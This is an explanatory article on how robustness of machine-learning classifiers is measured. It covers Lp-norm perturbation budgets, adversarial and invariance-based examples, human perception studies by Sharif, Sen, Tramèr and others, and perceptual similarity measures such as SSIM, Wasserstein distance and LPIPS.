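# Metrics for robustness and input similarity in machine learning

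## What a robustness metric is and why it needs a measure of similarity

A robustness metric measures how well a machine-learning model's output holds up when its input changes. The change may come from a dirty lens, a failing sensor, bad weather, or someone trying to make the model err. Engineers want such metrics because a model can label nearly every test image correctly and still mislabel one of them after a change too slight for anyone to notice.

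The standard glossary of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), builds on that definition to measure robustness as a model's correctness (the probability that it labels an input correctly) before a perturbation (any change to the input or to another component) minus its correctness afterward. A model whose correctness falls from 95% to 80% scores 0.15, and a lower score means a more robust model.

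The subtraction does not determine which perturbations count. If someone replaces a photograph of a stop sign with one of a cat, the model should change its answer. Whoever computes the score therefore needs a second measure, of how similar two inputs are, to separate the changes that should affect the answer from those that should not. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from this second measure.

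### Classifiers, perturbations and norm balls

Most of the literature deals with classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a list of numbers. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. All possible lists of that length make up the input space, and nearly all of them look like static. A perturbation r is a list of the same length, added to x number by number to give x + r.

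A norm assigns a size, written ||r||, to a perturbation. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. L2 is ordinary straight-line length, and L∞ keeps only the largest single change. Once an analyst fixes a perturbation budget ε, the inputs within ε of x form a norm ball around x. The classifier is locally robust at x if it gives the same label everywhere in that ball:

for every r with ||r|| ≤ ε, f(x + r) = f(x).

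An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within the budget, so that the model errs. If the model is correct on x, a single adversarial example is enough to violate the condition.

Local robustness doesn't depend on the true label, so a classifier that answers "cat" to everything is locally robust at every point. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes a version that requires only a constant prediction from a stricter one that also requires the prediction to be correct. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly throughout the ball, uses the stricter version.

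Local robustness covers one input, and global robustness is meant to cover all of them. No useful classifier can meet the condition at every point, because any classifier that uses two labels has a decision boundary, a surface where the label changes, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. Researchers have therefore changed the definition in several ways. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), the model has an extra label for "cannot certify", and the inputs that get this label separate regions with different labels. The property in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies only to inputs on which the network is confident enough, though these may include meaningless noise. Other definitions limit how much the output may change, or combine local results from many test inputs into a profile. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness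 Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) compares such definitions and finds no agreed one.

In practice, people check local robustness at a sample of inputs. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that there is no principled guidance on which inputs to pick. People typically pick them ad hoc.

### The problem as certification engineers stated it

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the DEEL research programme, examines what keeps machine learning out of certified systems such as aircraft and trains. It starts from DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, under which robust software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Engineers can specify what counts as abnormal for a temperature sensor, but nobody can list every abnormal input for a camera that has to find pedestrians. Engineers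 can still study the effect of "small perturbations", but the results depend on how they define that term.

The group found both measures inadequate. On similarity, they observed that most papers on local robustness use balls in L1, L2 or L∞, and they held that no such distance captures what makes two images, or other high-dimensional inputs, alike. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a person looking at it, but the pixel values change sharply along edges, so the norm of the change can be large. The L2 change can be small when a distant pedestrian only a few pixels tall is painted over, even though this removes the one thing that mattered in the image.

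Papers on attacks and defences often report the number of adversarial examples found at a given distance from the samples in a dataset, which the group called unacceptable for critical systems. Elsewhere in the white paper, the group wrote that failing to find an adversarial example proves nothing about local robustness, and that, as of 2021, new attacks had broken each published defence within weeks. A low count may therefore reflect a weak attack. For critical functions, the group wanted a figure or a bound for the effect of the lack of robustness on the system's reliability in all foreseeable operating conditions. A count of adversarial examples cannot provide this because it leaves out how often such inputs occur in service and what happens when they do.

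Both complaints reflect the group's general view that metrics are "choices of the analyst". The world does not come with a metric built in, though a metric ought to track something that really happens. Generating perturbations at random doesn't avoid this choice, because a human has already decided what kinds to draw from and how large they may be. Terminology is also a choice. Delseny and colleagues use "global robustness" for the combined effect of many factors, including design decisions and internal parameters, which is a much broader meaning than the condition above.

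The view seems right, but some choices of similarity measure are still better than others. For example, an analyst who models fog can check the model against real fog. The view does rule out quoting a robustness score without the similarity measure and budget used to compute it.

### Two classifiers and three norms

A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of similarity measure matters. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from its weights w and an offset b, and picks the label by the sign of the score. Suppose one classifier has weights (5, 0), another has weights (3, 4), and their offsets are set so that both give the same input x a score of 1. Which one is more robust at x depends on how similarity is measured.

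*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) measures worst-case robustness by the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which is the distance from the input x to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, this distance is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The dual of L2 is L2 itself, while L∞ and L1 are duals of each other, so if the perturbation is measured in L∞, the weights are measured in L1.

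| Norm on the perturbation | Norm of the weights to divide by | Distance for (5, 0) | Distance for (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2: 5 and 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L∞ | L1: 5 and 7 | 0.2 | 0.143 |
| L1 | L∞: 5 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

In L2 the classifiers tie. In L∞ the (5, 0) classifier is more robust, and in L1 the (3, 4) classifier is.

The score of the (5, 0) classifier depends only on the first coordinate, so an attacker has to lower that coordinate by 0.2, and a change to one coordinate has the same size in every norm. Against the (3, 4) classifier, the distance depends on the norm. L∞ measures only the largest change to any coordinate, so an attacker can lower both coordinates by 1/7, which takes 3/7 + 4/7 = 1 off the score. L1 adds the changes together, so the attacker does best to change only the coordinate with weight 4, lowering it by 1/4. As a result, only (5, 0) passes a test with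 an L∞ budget of 0.15, and only (3, 4) passes a test with an L1 budget of 0.22.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) shows that changing the norm multiplies all distances from inputs to a linear classifier's decision boundary by the same factor. This factor depends on the classifier's weights, so two classifiers can swap places in a robustness ranking when the norm changes. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so changing the norm can do more than rescale their distances.

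Besides a norm, an evaluation needs a scale for telling a small perturbation from a large one, as Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) stress in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, researchers often use an L∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level colour scale. Risse et al. knew of no published reason for the customary values.

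The right norm depends on the kind of input error that matters. Franceschi and colleagues match L1 to sparse noise, where a few pixels turn black or white, and L∞ to the slight error that rounding introduces in every pixel. An engineer worried about dead pixels and an engineer worried about rounding could both be right even if they ranked the two classifiers in opposite orders.

### Distances, and similarity measures that are not distances

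Every norm yields a distance between inputs, namely the size of their difference. Mathematicians reserve the word "distance" (or "metric", in a narrower sense than in "robustness metric") for functions that obey certain axioms. The psychologist Amos Tversky listed three:

- Minimality: the distance from a thing to itself is zero, and no other distance is smaller.
- Symmetry: a is as far from b as b is from a.
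- The triangle inequality: going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going directly.

Textbooks usually add that only identical things lie at distance zero.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgements of similarity fit these axioms badly. He challenged minimality with recognition experiments in which people identified an object as some other object more often than as itself. He challenged symmetry by reporting that people judge an ellipse to be more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse, and North Korea to be more like China than the reverse. His case against the triangle inequality was weaker, as he admitted, because his examples cast doubt on the axiom without refuting it. In one, Jamaica resembles Cuba because the two are neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common.

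Tversky's alternative treats each thing as a set of features. The similarity of one thing to another is the total weight of the features they share, minus α times the weight of those only the first has, minus β times the weight of those only the second has. Suppose a and b share four features, a has one of its own, b has three of its own, and every feature weighs 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the similarity of a to b is 4 − 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, and that of b to a is 4 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5. Because α is larger than β, a is more similar to b than b is to a, since a has fewer features of its own.

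Engineers can have similar reasons to drop an axiom when they compare images or texts. They may want two exposures of the same road sign to have a distance of zero, even though the pixels differ. If one image is a clean reference and the other a degraded copy, the images play different roles, so the distance need not be symmetric. And if one text shares a topic with a second, and the second shares its phrasing with a third, we can infer little from this about how similar the first and third are.

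Dropping the triangle inequality makes robustness proofs harder to reuse. Suppose a proof shows that no input within R of x gets a different label from x. The inequality then implies that no input within R − d of a neighbour x′ at distance d from x gets a different label either. Without it, every neighbour needs its own proof. But satisfying the axioms guarantees very little. As Tversky noted, a function that gives 0 to identical things and 1 to all other pairs satisfies every axiom, yet it cannot distinguish faint noise from a different photograph. The broader term "similarity measure", meaning any function that scores how alike two inputs are, is therefore more suitable here than "distance".

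Outputs can need a similarity measure too. Some vision models return an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, and two embeddings are hardly ever exactly equal. One metric in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) is the smallest cosine similarity between any two embeddings of many perturbed versions of an image, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The metric has four of the five properties that the paper lists as desirable. It lacks the fifth because, at the low end of the scale, more evenly scattered embeddings can score better: two opposite embeddings score −1, while three spread evenly around a circle score −0.5.

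### Worst case, average and probability

Robustness metrics that use the same similarity measure and budget can still measure different things about the inputs within that budget.

Worst-case metrics assess whether any perturbation within the budget changes the output. For a single input, they include the distance to the decision boundary and the certified radius, a distance within which a proof or statistical guarantee rules out a change. For a test set, they include robust accuracy. Worst-case metrics are appropriate when there is an adversary, who will search for a perturbation that works.

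Average-case metrics describe how the model performs overall on perturbed inputs. Examples include accuracy on blurred or foggy images and the drop in correctness described at the start of this section. For networks that predict a quantity, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on the mean squared error under a given perturbation.

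A common summary of robustness is the mean distance to the decision boundary over a dataset, which averages the worst case for each sample. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) warns that this mean depends on how many easy and hard samples the dataset happens to contain. The minimum over the dataset is even more sensitive, since removing one sample can change it.

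Probabilistic robustness measures how likely the model is to stay correct when the perturbation r is drawn at random from a stated distribution, which the analyst also has to choose. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, defines it for an input x with true label y as the probability that f(x + r) = y. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the aim as robustness to most perturbations rather than to all. Probabilistic robustness is close to average-case metrics, because averaging this probability over a dataset gives the accuracy under that noise. But it also gives a figure for each input, which an engineer can compare with an acceptable failure rate.

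Robustness to random noise and robustness to worst-case perturbations can differ greatly. For linear classifiers in L2, Franceschi and colleagues proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation, up to constants, to change the label with a given small probability, where d is the number of coordinates. For an image of 150,528 numbers, √d is about 388. A model can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a deliberate change hundreds of times smaller. Trained networks show a similar gap. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on random perturbations raised probabilistic robustness while worst-case robustness stayed near zero.

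Conversely, a classifier that is correct at every point of a ball is correct with probability 1 under any noise that stays inside the ball.

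## Pixel distances: the Lp norms

L1, L2 and L∞ belong to one family of formulas, the Lp norms. For a perturbation r and any p of at least 1,

||r||ₚ = (|r₁|ᵖ + |r₂|ᵖ + |r₃|ᵖ + …)^(1/p),

with one term for each coordinate. The larger p is, the more the biggest single change dominates the sum, and L∞ is the limit in which nothing else counts. Researchers also use L0, the number of coordinates that change at all. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 size the same, but papers list it with the others.

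An L0 bound lets an attacker change only a few pixels, but by any amount, while an L∞ bound lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. L1 and L2 bounds allow the change to be either concentrated in a few pixels or spread over many, but L2 penalizes concentration more. Changing one value by 0.5 has the same L1 norm as changing ten values by 0.05, and the same L2 norm as changing a hundred values by 0.05.

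The photographs in CIFAR-10 have 32 × 32 colour pixels, or 3,072 values, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, three simple changes have these sizes:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| A vertical edge between black and white moves sideways by one pixel | 96 | 96 | 9.80 | 1 |

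The first change is at most a faint haze over the whole picture and the second is a single white dot, but their L2 norms are nearly equal. The L1 norm of the haze is about the same as that of the moved edge.

The customary budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, and they define different tests. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, three and a half times the L2 budget. An attacker could change only 254 values by that much and stay within the L2 budget. But the L2 budget also allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about 16 times what the L∞ budget allows. Neither ball contains the other, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

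### Why researchers adopted the norms

Broadly, an adversarial example is any input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this definition is hard to work with because it depends on a human judgement of the right answer. Researchers therefore restricted the attacker to small perturbations of a labelled test image and assumed that these leave the label unchanged.

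Once the definition contains a norm, a program can check whether a perturbation is allowed. Norms are also easy to optimise over. A common attack moves the image in small steps that raise the model's error, and after each step it puts the image back inside the ball. For L∞, this only requires limiting each value's change to ε. Two teams that use the same norm and budget can also compare their scores. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, called norms "convenient to implement and to study mathematically", though he added that some preserve labels better than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that L1, L2 and L∞ each had a leading attack. The use of Lp norms also spread beyond images. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes them as the de facto standard, used to approximate human perception in images and to represent some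 arbitrary limit on the attacker in other domains.

The argument for L∞ originally came from how devices store images. An 8-bit file rounds each value to one of 256 levels, so a classifier should ignore changes small enough to disappear in the rounding. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the use of L∞ to this argument and calls it "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". Rounding moves a value by at most half a level, so the argument supports the norm better than it supports a budget of 8/255, which is 16 times as large.

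Goodfellow made a slightly different case for L∞ using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. He showed pairs of digits with different labels that were closer together in L0, L1 and L2 than a digit was to a noisy copy of itself. One pair was only 19.9 apart in L1, but at least one pixel differed by 0.996, almost the full range, so no small L∞ ball around either digit contains the other.

Few papers give any such reason. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27, each with more than 100 citations, that used pixel norms in attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. Risse and colleagues criticized the budgets on much the same grounds.

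### Harmless changes with large norms

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes two ways a norm could fail as a measure of similarity. Closeness in the norm is not necessary for similarity if two images can look alike without being close, and it is not sufficient if two close images can look different.

Two images can look alike without being close in Lp distance. The moved edge in the table above is one example, at almost 20 times the customary L2 limit. Sharif and colleagues gave two more, both 32 × 32 photographs that earlier researchers had rotated and shifted slightly, causing a network to mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. A person sees nearly the same picture as before, but in each photograph at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the L∞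 distance was at least 0.87, about 28 times the usual limit of 8/255.

An attack that stays inside the usual ball cannot find such images, so a good score against that attack is not evidence that a model handles them correctly. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models made robust to L∞ perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts.

### Small norms that hide a different picture

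The opposite failure distorts a robustness score more. Robust accuracy requires the model to predict the original label everywhere in the ball, so if the ball contains an image of something else, the metric counts the correct label for that image as an error.

To show that such pictures exist, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten categories. For each norm, one group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw images altered within a similar limit to fool both the network and people. The table gives the share of correct labels.

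| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, just under 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L0 experiment, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's response, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average. No edited digit got its original label from a majority of participants, who were about as confident in their answers as the people who saw clean digits.

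The other two rows should be read with more caution because their budgets are large. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual 0.5, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 by experiment because they found no published limit for L2 changes that people cannot see. They conceded that lower thresholds might stop people from being fooled, but warned that they could also rule out genuine attacks. The study therefore refutes the general claim that a small norm guarantees a similar picture, but it doesn't settle whether 8/255 is small enough.

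### When people notice a change

Sharif and colleagues tested what people saw in an image, while Sen and colleagues tested when people noticed any change to it. Sen and colleagues also found a way to test every Lp norm at once.

If people judged changes to a photograph by some Lp norm, they would notice a change exactly when its size in that norm reached a threshold for that photograph. A perturbation that changes s of the pixel values by the same amount a and leaves the rest alone has Lp size a × s^(1/p), wherever the changed values lie. People should therefore begin to notice any two such perturbations of the same photograph with the same s at the same a. If they don't, no choice of p matches how people judge changes.

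The experiment used three photographs that are popular in research on attacks (a panda, a macaw and a cat), each resized to 299 × 299 pixels. For each photograph, the team prepared ten perturbation directions, fixed patterns of change that a participant could make stronger or weaker. Eight of these each changed a set of values by equal amounts. The sets ranged in size from one value to all 268,203, and they differed in colour and shape. Some were rectangles, some were scattered dots, and one covered the animal's eyes. The other two directions came from well-known attacks on the image classifier Inception V3.

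Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time, and stopped when the image looked just noticeably different from the original. They could go back to the original at any time, and could give up if they still saw no difference at step 128. The team enrolled 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Four extra trials tested their attention with a photograph that suddenly turned very noisy at step 20. The team excluded anyone who stopped more than two steps from that point in any of these trials, which left 42 people.

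The decisive comparison was between two directions for the cat image that each changed 288 red values. The median scale at which participants noticed the change was 62 when the values were scattered across the image and 37 when they were around the eyes. At a scale of 50, the two changes have identical L0, L1, L2 and L∞ sizes, but at least half of the participants would have noticed the one around the eyes, and at least half would have missed the scattered one. If both thresholds had the same distribution, a gap this large would occur in about one in 100,000 experiments.

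The panda image produced two more results of this kind. Participants noticed a change to 288 values at a median of 31 when it affected all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, but only at 57.5 when it affected the red values of 288 scattered pixels. They also noticed a change to a central square sooner than a change to the whole image (at medians of 6 and 9.5), even though the whole-image change involved almost nine times as many values. The team suspected that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, identifies the underlying problem as the equal weight an Lp norm gives every pixel, since people rely more on edges and on the parts of a scene that draw attention.

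Sen and colleagues then tried three measures from outside the Lp family, and none of them gave a constant threshold either:

- Earth mover's distance is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one image's histogram of pixel values into the other's. On the cat, the whole-image change had to reach a far larger distance than a change to a small rectangle before people noticed it. A histogram also leaves out where in the image a value sits, so this version of the measure can't explain the result with the eyes.
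- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local structure. On the panda, its value at the moment of noticing differed between the whole-image change and one of the attacks.
- The embedding distance was the L2 distance between Inception V3's internal representations of the two images. On the macaw, the median at the moment of noticing was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for one of the attacks. That attack was aimed at Inception V3 itself, so it is no surprise that it moved the embedding a long way, and an embedding from another network might have done better.

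An incorrect measure can still be a usable approximation. The team took each measure's values at the moment of noticing, put them on a common scale and calculated their spread. The L3 norm had the smallest spread of any measure tested, though it was still considerable.

The ranking is based on 42 people, three photographs and ten patterns of change. None of the patterns was a shift or a rotation, where any pixel norm would have done badly. The participants could also check the original, which someone inspecting images at work often cannot do. Sen and colleagues didn't claim to know the correct measure, since how to model human vision is an open question in psychology. Their negative result needs much less evidence than the ranking, because one reliable pair of changes with equal norms and unequal thresholds is enough to show that no Lp norm exactly captures what people notice.

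The two studies apply to different uses of a robustness metric. If an attacker has to get past a human inspector, the relevant threshold is the point at which people notice a change. Borji argues that this case is less common than the literature implies. A system that verifies millions of faces has no person checking the inputs, and a self-driving car should read a stop sign correctly even when someone has visibly defaced it. For such systems, the relevant question is whether the correct label is still the same, which is closer to what Sharif and colleagues measured.

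### Invariance-based adversarial examples

An invariance-based adversarial example is the reverse of the usual kind, because a change within the budget alters the true label but not the model's answer. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a model that is too insensitive still classifies it as a 3. The test for local robustness cannot detect this error because it requires the model to give the same answer throughout the ball.

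They ran their experiments on MNIST, the only image dataset on which models were robust within large balls. They used L∞ budgets of up to 0.4, enough to fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and lighten the black background from 0 to 0.4. To build examples automatically, they took a test digit, searched the training images of other digits for the closest one (allowing small rotations and shifts), and moved the test digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At a budget of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones.

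Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model that was proven to give the original label for 87% of the MNIST test digits under every L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. But it agreed with the people's labels on only 60% of them, according to the paper's introduction (the results section gives 63%). It agreed with the people's labels on 12% of the 50 hand-made examples, which is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof is valid, but it guarantees one answer throughout a ball that also contains pictures of other digits, where that answer is wrong.

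Greater robustness made this problem worse. On the automatically generated examples that changed people's answers at a budget of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a model that had kept 60% robust accuracy at the same budget in earlier tests, agreed 8% of the time.

Choosing a better budget helps only partly, because the smallest perturbation that turns an image into a picture of another class differs from image to image. A budget below that size leaves larger but harmless changes untested, while a budget above it rewards models for wrong answers, so no shared budget suits every image. In one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, an L2 change of 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible.

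Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because an aligned distance would let anyone label a new image by finding its nearest labelled example. The result applies to every distance between inputs, so it also limits measures designed to replace the Lp norms.

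### Invalid images at the customary budget

An L∞ budget of 0.4 is almost 13 times the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST results don't show whether the smaller ball is safe. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a model that reached 73.71% robust accuracy, the best result at the time, under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They then gave the 2,629 altered test images that the model got wrong to three members of their own team and to GPT-4.

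They called an altered image valid if two of these four labelled it correctly, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. This made 727 images invalid, about 7% of the 10,000 test images. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a clear picture of the wrong thing, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model. In the others, no object was clearly visible. Removing the invalid images raised the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

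The study also estimated that people would get 90.46% on the full set of attacked images. This estimate is based on three researchers who knew the project, and it assumes that people would read all of the other 7,371 images correctly. The attack also doesn't account for all of the errors, since the three misread roughly one in ten of the clean images. They averaged about 64% on the altered images and about 25 points more on the clean versions. Extrapolations from the study's many training runs also showed robust accuracy levelling off near 90%, however large the model and training set. The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but with so few people it could be a coincidence.

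AutoAttack builds its images against a particular model, so deleting the 727 images would not prevent invalid images when it attacks another model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks. If that holds generally, invalid images will distort scores more as models become more robust.

Researchers still use the budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe 8/255 in L∞ as the most common case for CIFAR and use it. They write that networks are "nowhere near as robust as human vision", or at least that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. This is true of most of the 2,629 images, but not of the 727.

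### The case for Lp robustness as a minimal test

The norms can reasonably be defended even if they don't match human perception. If a ball is small enough that every image in it deserves the same label, any acceptable model should give them all that label. A model that fails to do so has a defect, though passing is only one requirement among many. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) come close to this position in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, a forerunner of the MNIST study above. They criticise the norms at length but still call robustness in Lp "a useful benchmark task".

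Some evidence suggests that the test also reflects a network's behaviour outside the ball. Salvatore and colleagues took the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and estimated how many independent directions it extends in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower estimates. But even the most robust networks confidently assigned a class to vast numbers of images that no person would put in it.

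Borji objects that the bound on perturbations has made the problem contrived and led researchers to concentrate on the wrong kinds of model. This is a fair complaint about a field that treats one score as its goal, but it has less force against the test itself, since a model that also withstands rotation, blur and shadow would still have to classify images correctly under small perturbations. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that even models they trained to resist only small L∞ changes, below 0.1 on MNIST, did worse on invariance-based examples than an undefended network. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness when developers trained the model specifically to pass it.

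The defence depends on the ball being small enough, which someone has to check by looking at the images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it is small enough for most of the test set but not all of it. Sharif and colleagues explain why combining several measures doesn't remove the need to check. Accepting images that are close in either of two measures admits every misleading image that either one admits, while requiring closeness in both excludes every harmless image that either one excludes. They recommended testing images on people as well as with a formula.

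## Image similarity measures built to match human perception

Engineers who compress or transmit images needed a way to measure visible damage long before anyone attacked a classifier. A common measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), uses the logarithm of the mean squared error, so it ranks changes to an image exactly as the L2 norm does. Later measures compare small patches of the two images, how brightness is distributed across them, or the activations they produce in a neural network.

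### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues published in 2004, moves a small window across both images and compares the patches x and y at each position. It uses each patch's mean brightness μ, its standard deviation σ (a measure of contrast), and the covariance σₓᵧ, which is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. Three terms compare luminance, contrast and structure:

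l = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)

c = (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

s = (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)

The score for a patch is l × c × s, and SSIM is the average over all positions. Identical images score 1. The constants keep the fractions stable when a patch is dark or flat. For pixel values from 0 to 1 they are usually C₁ = 0.0001, C₂ = 0.0009 and C₃ = C₂/2.

SSIM can differ widely between changes with the same L∞ norm, such as 8/255. Brightening every pixel of a mid-grey patch by 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.998. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8/255 gives about 0.48 if the patch is flat, but 0.99 if it already has a strong texture (σ = 0.2). People also see grain more easily in a clear sky than in gravel. But SSIM compares patches at the same position, so slightly shifting a detailed image can lower the score a lot.

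### Wasserstein distance between images

Wasserstein distance handles shifts better. It treats the brightness of each pixel as a pile of sand and asks how much work it takes to rearrange one image's piles into the other's. A transport plan Π lists how much mass Πᵢⱼ moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

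W(x, y) = min Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

where the mass leaving each pixel must match x and the mass arriving must match y. Sen and colleagues had tested a version that moves values within a histogram, which ignores where pixels are. Here the position is what counts.

Moving a white dot on a black background by ten pixels instead of one gives the same L2 distance but a Wasserstein distance ten times larger. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) applied common real-world changes to images and found that the Wasserstein distance grew roughly in proportion to their strength, while L2 did not. However, the Wasserstein distance requires both images to have the same total mass, and if an analyst rescales them to achieve this, multiplying the brightness of a whole image by a constant does not affect the distance.

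The Wasserstein distance is also hard to compute. For one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image, the transport plan has 1,024² entries, or just over a million. An attack has to bring its image back within the distance budget after every step. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) does this approximately, by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) checked the results with an exact solver at two budgets. The approximate method returned images whose true distance was always much smaller than the budget allowed. This made the attack substantially weaker, so a model tested with it looks more robust than it is.

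### LPIPS and the forced-choice test

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced the learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which, unlike SSIM and Wasserstein distance, is trained on human judgements. The paper also introduced BAPPS, a large collection of these judgements.

BAPPS uses a two-alternative forced-choice test. Participants see a reference image and two distorted copies, and choose the copy more similar to the reference. The distortions include traditional ones, ones produced by neural networks, and the output of programs that sharpen, colourise or enlarge pictures. In the part of BAPPS used for testing, five people judged each triplet. A similarity measure picks the copy at the smaller distance from the reference, and its score is the share of people who chose the same copy. If people split three to two, the highest possible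 score on that triplet is 60%, so even a perfect measure scores below 100% overall. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

LPIPS computes the distance between two images in four steps:

1. Run both through a network trained to classify photographs, often AlexNet, and record the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, these form a list with one number per feature channel.
2. Scale every list to length 1.
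3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel by a weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the positions in each layer and add the layers together.

A small extra network uses the distances of the two copies to predict how people chose, and training adjusts the LPIPS weights to improve the prediction (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023, *R-LPIPS*). Once fitted, LPIPS amounts to a squared L2 distance between two lists of features, each containing 31,872 numbers in the setup of *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026).

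*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) compared several measures on BAPPS. The table includes DISTS, another network-based measure, which tolerates differences in texture. The last column covers only the triplets on which all participants agreed.

| Measure | Agreement on all 36,344 triplets | Agreement on 12,227 unanimous triplets |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% | 79.7% |
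| SSIM | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| DISTS | 68.9% | 91.3% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 69.8% | 92.4% |

SSIM barely differs from L2. LPIPS makes fewer than half as many errors as either on the unanimous triplets, but its weights come from the same kind of judgements, which gives it an advantage.

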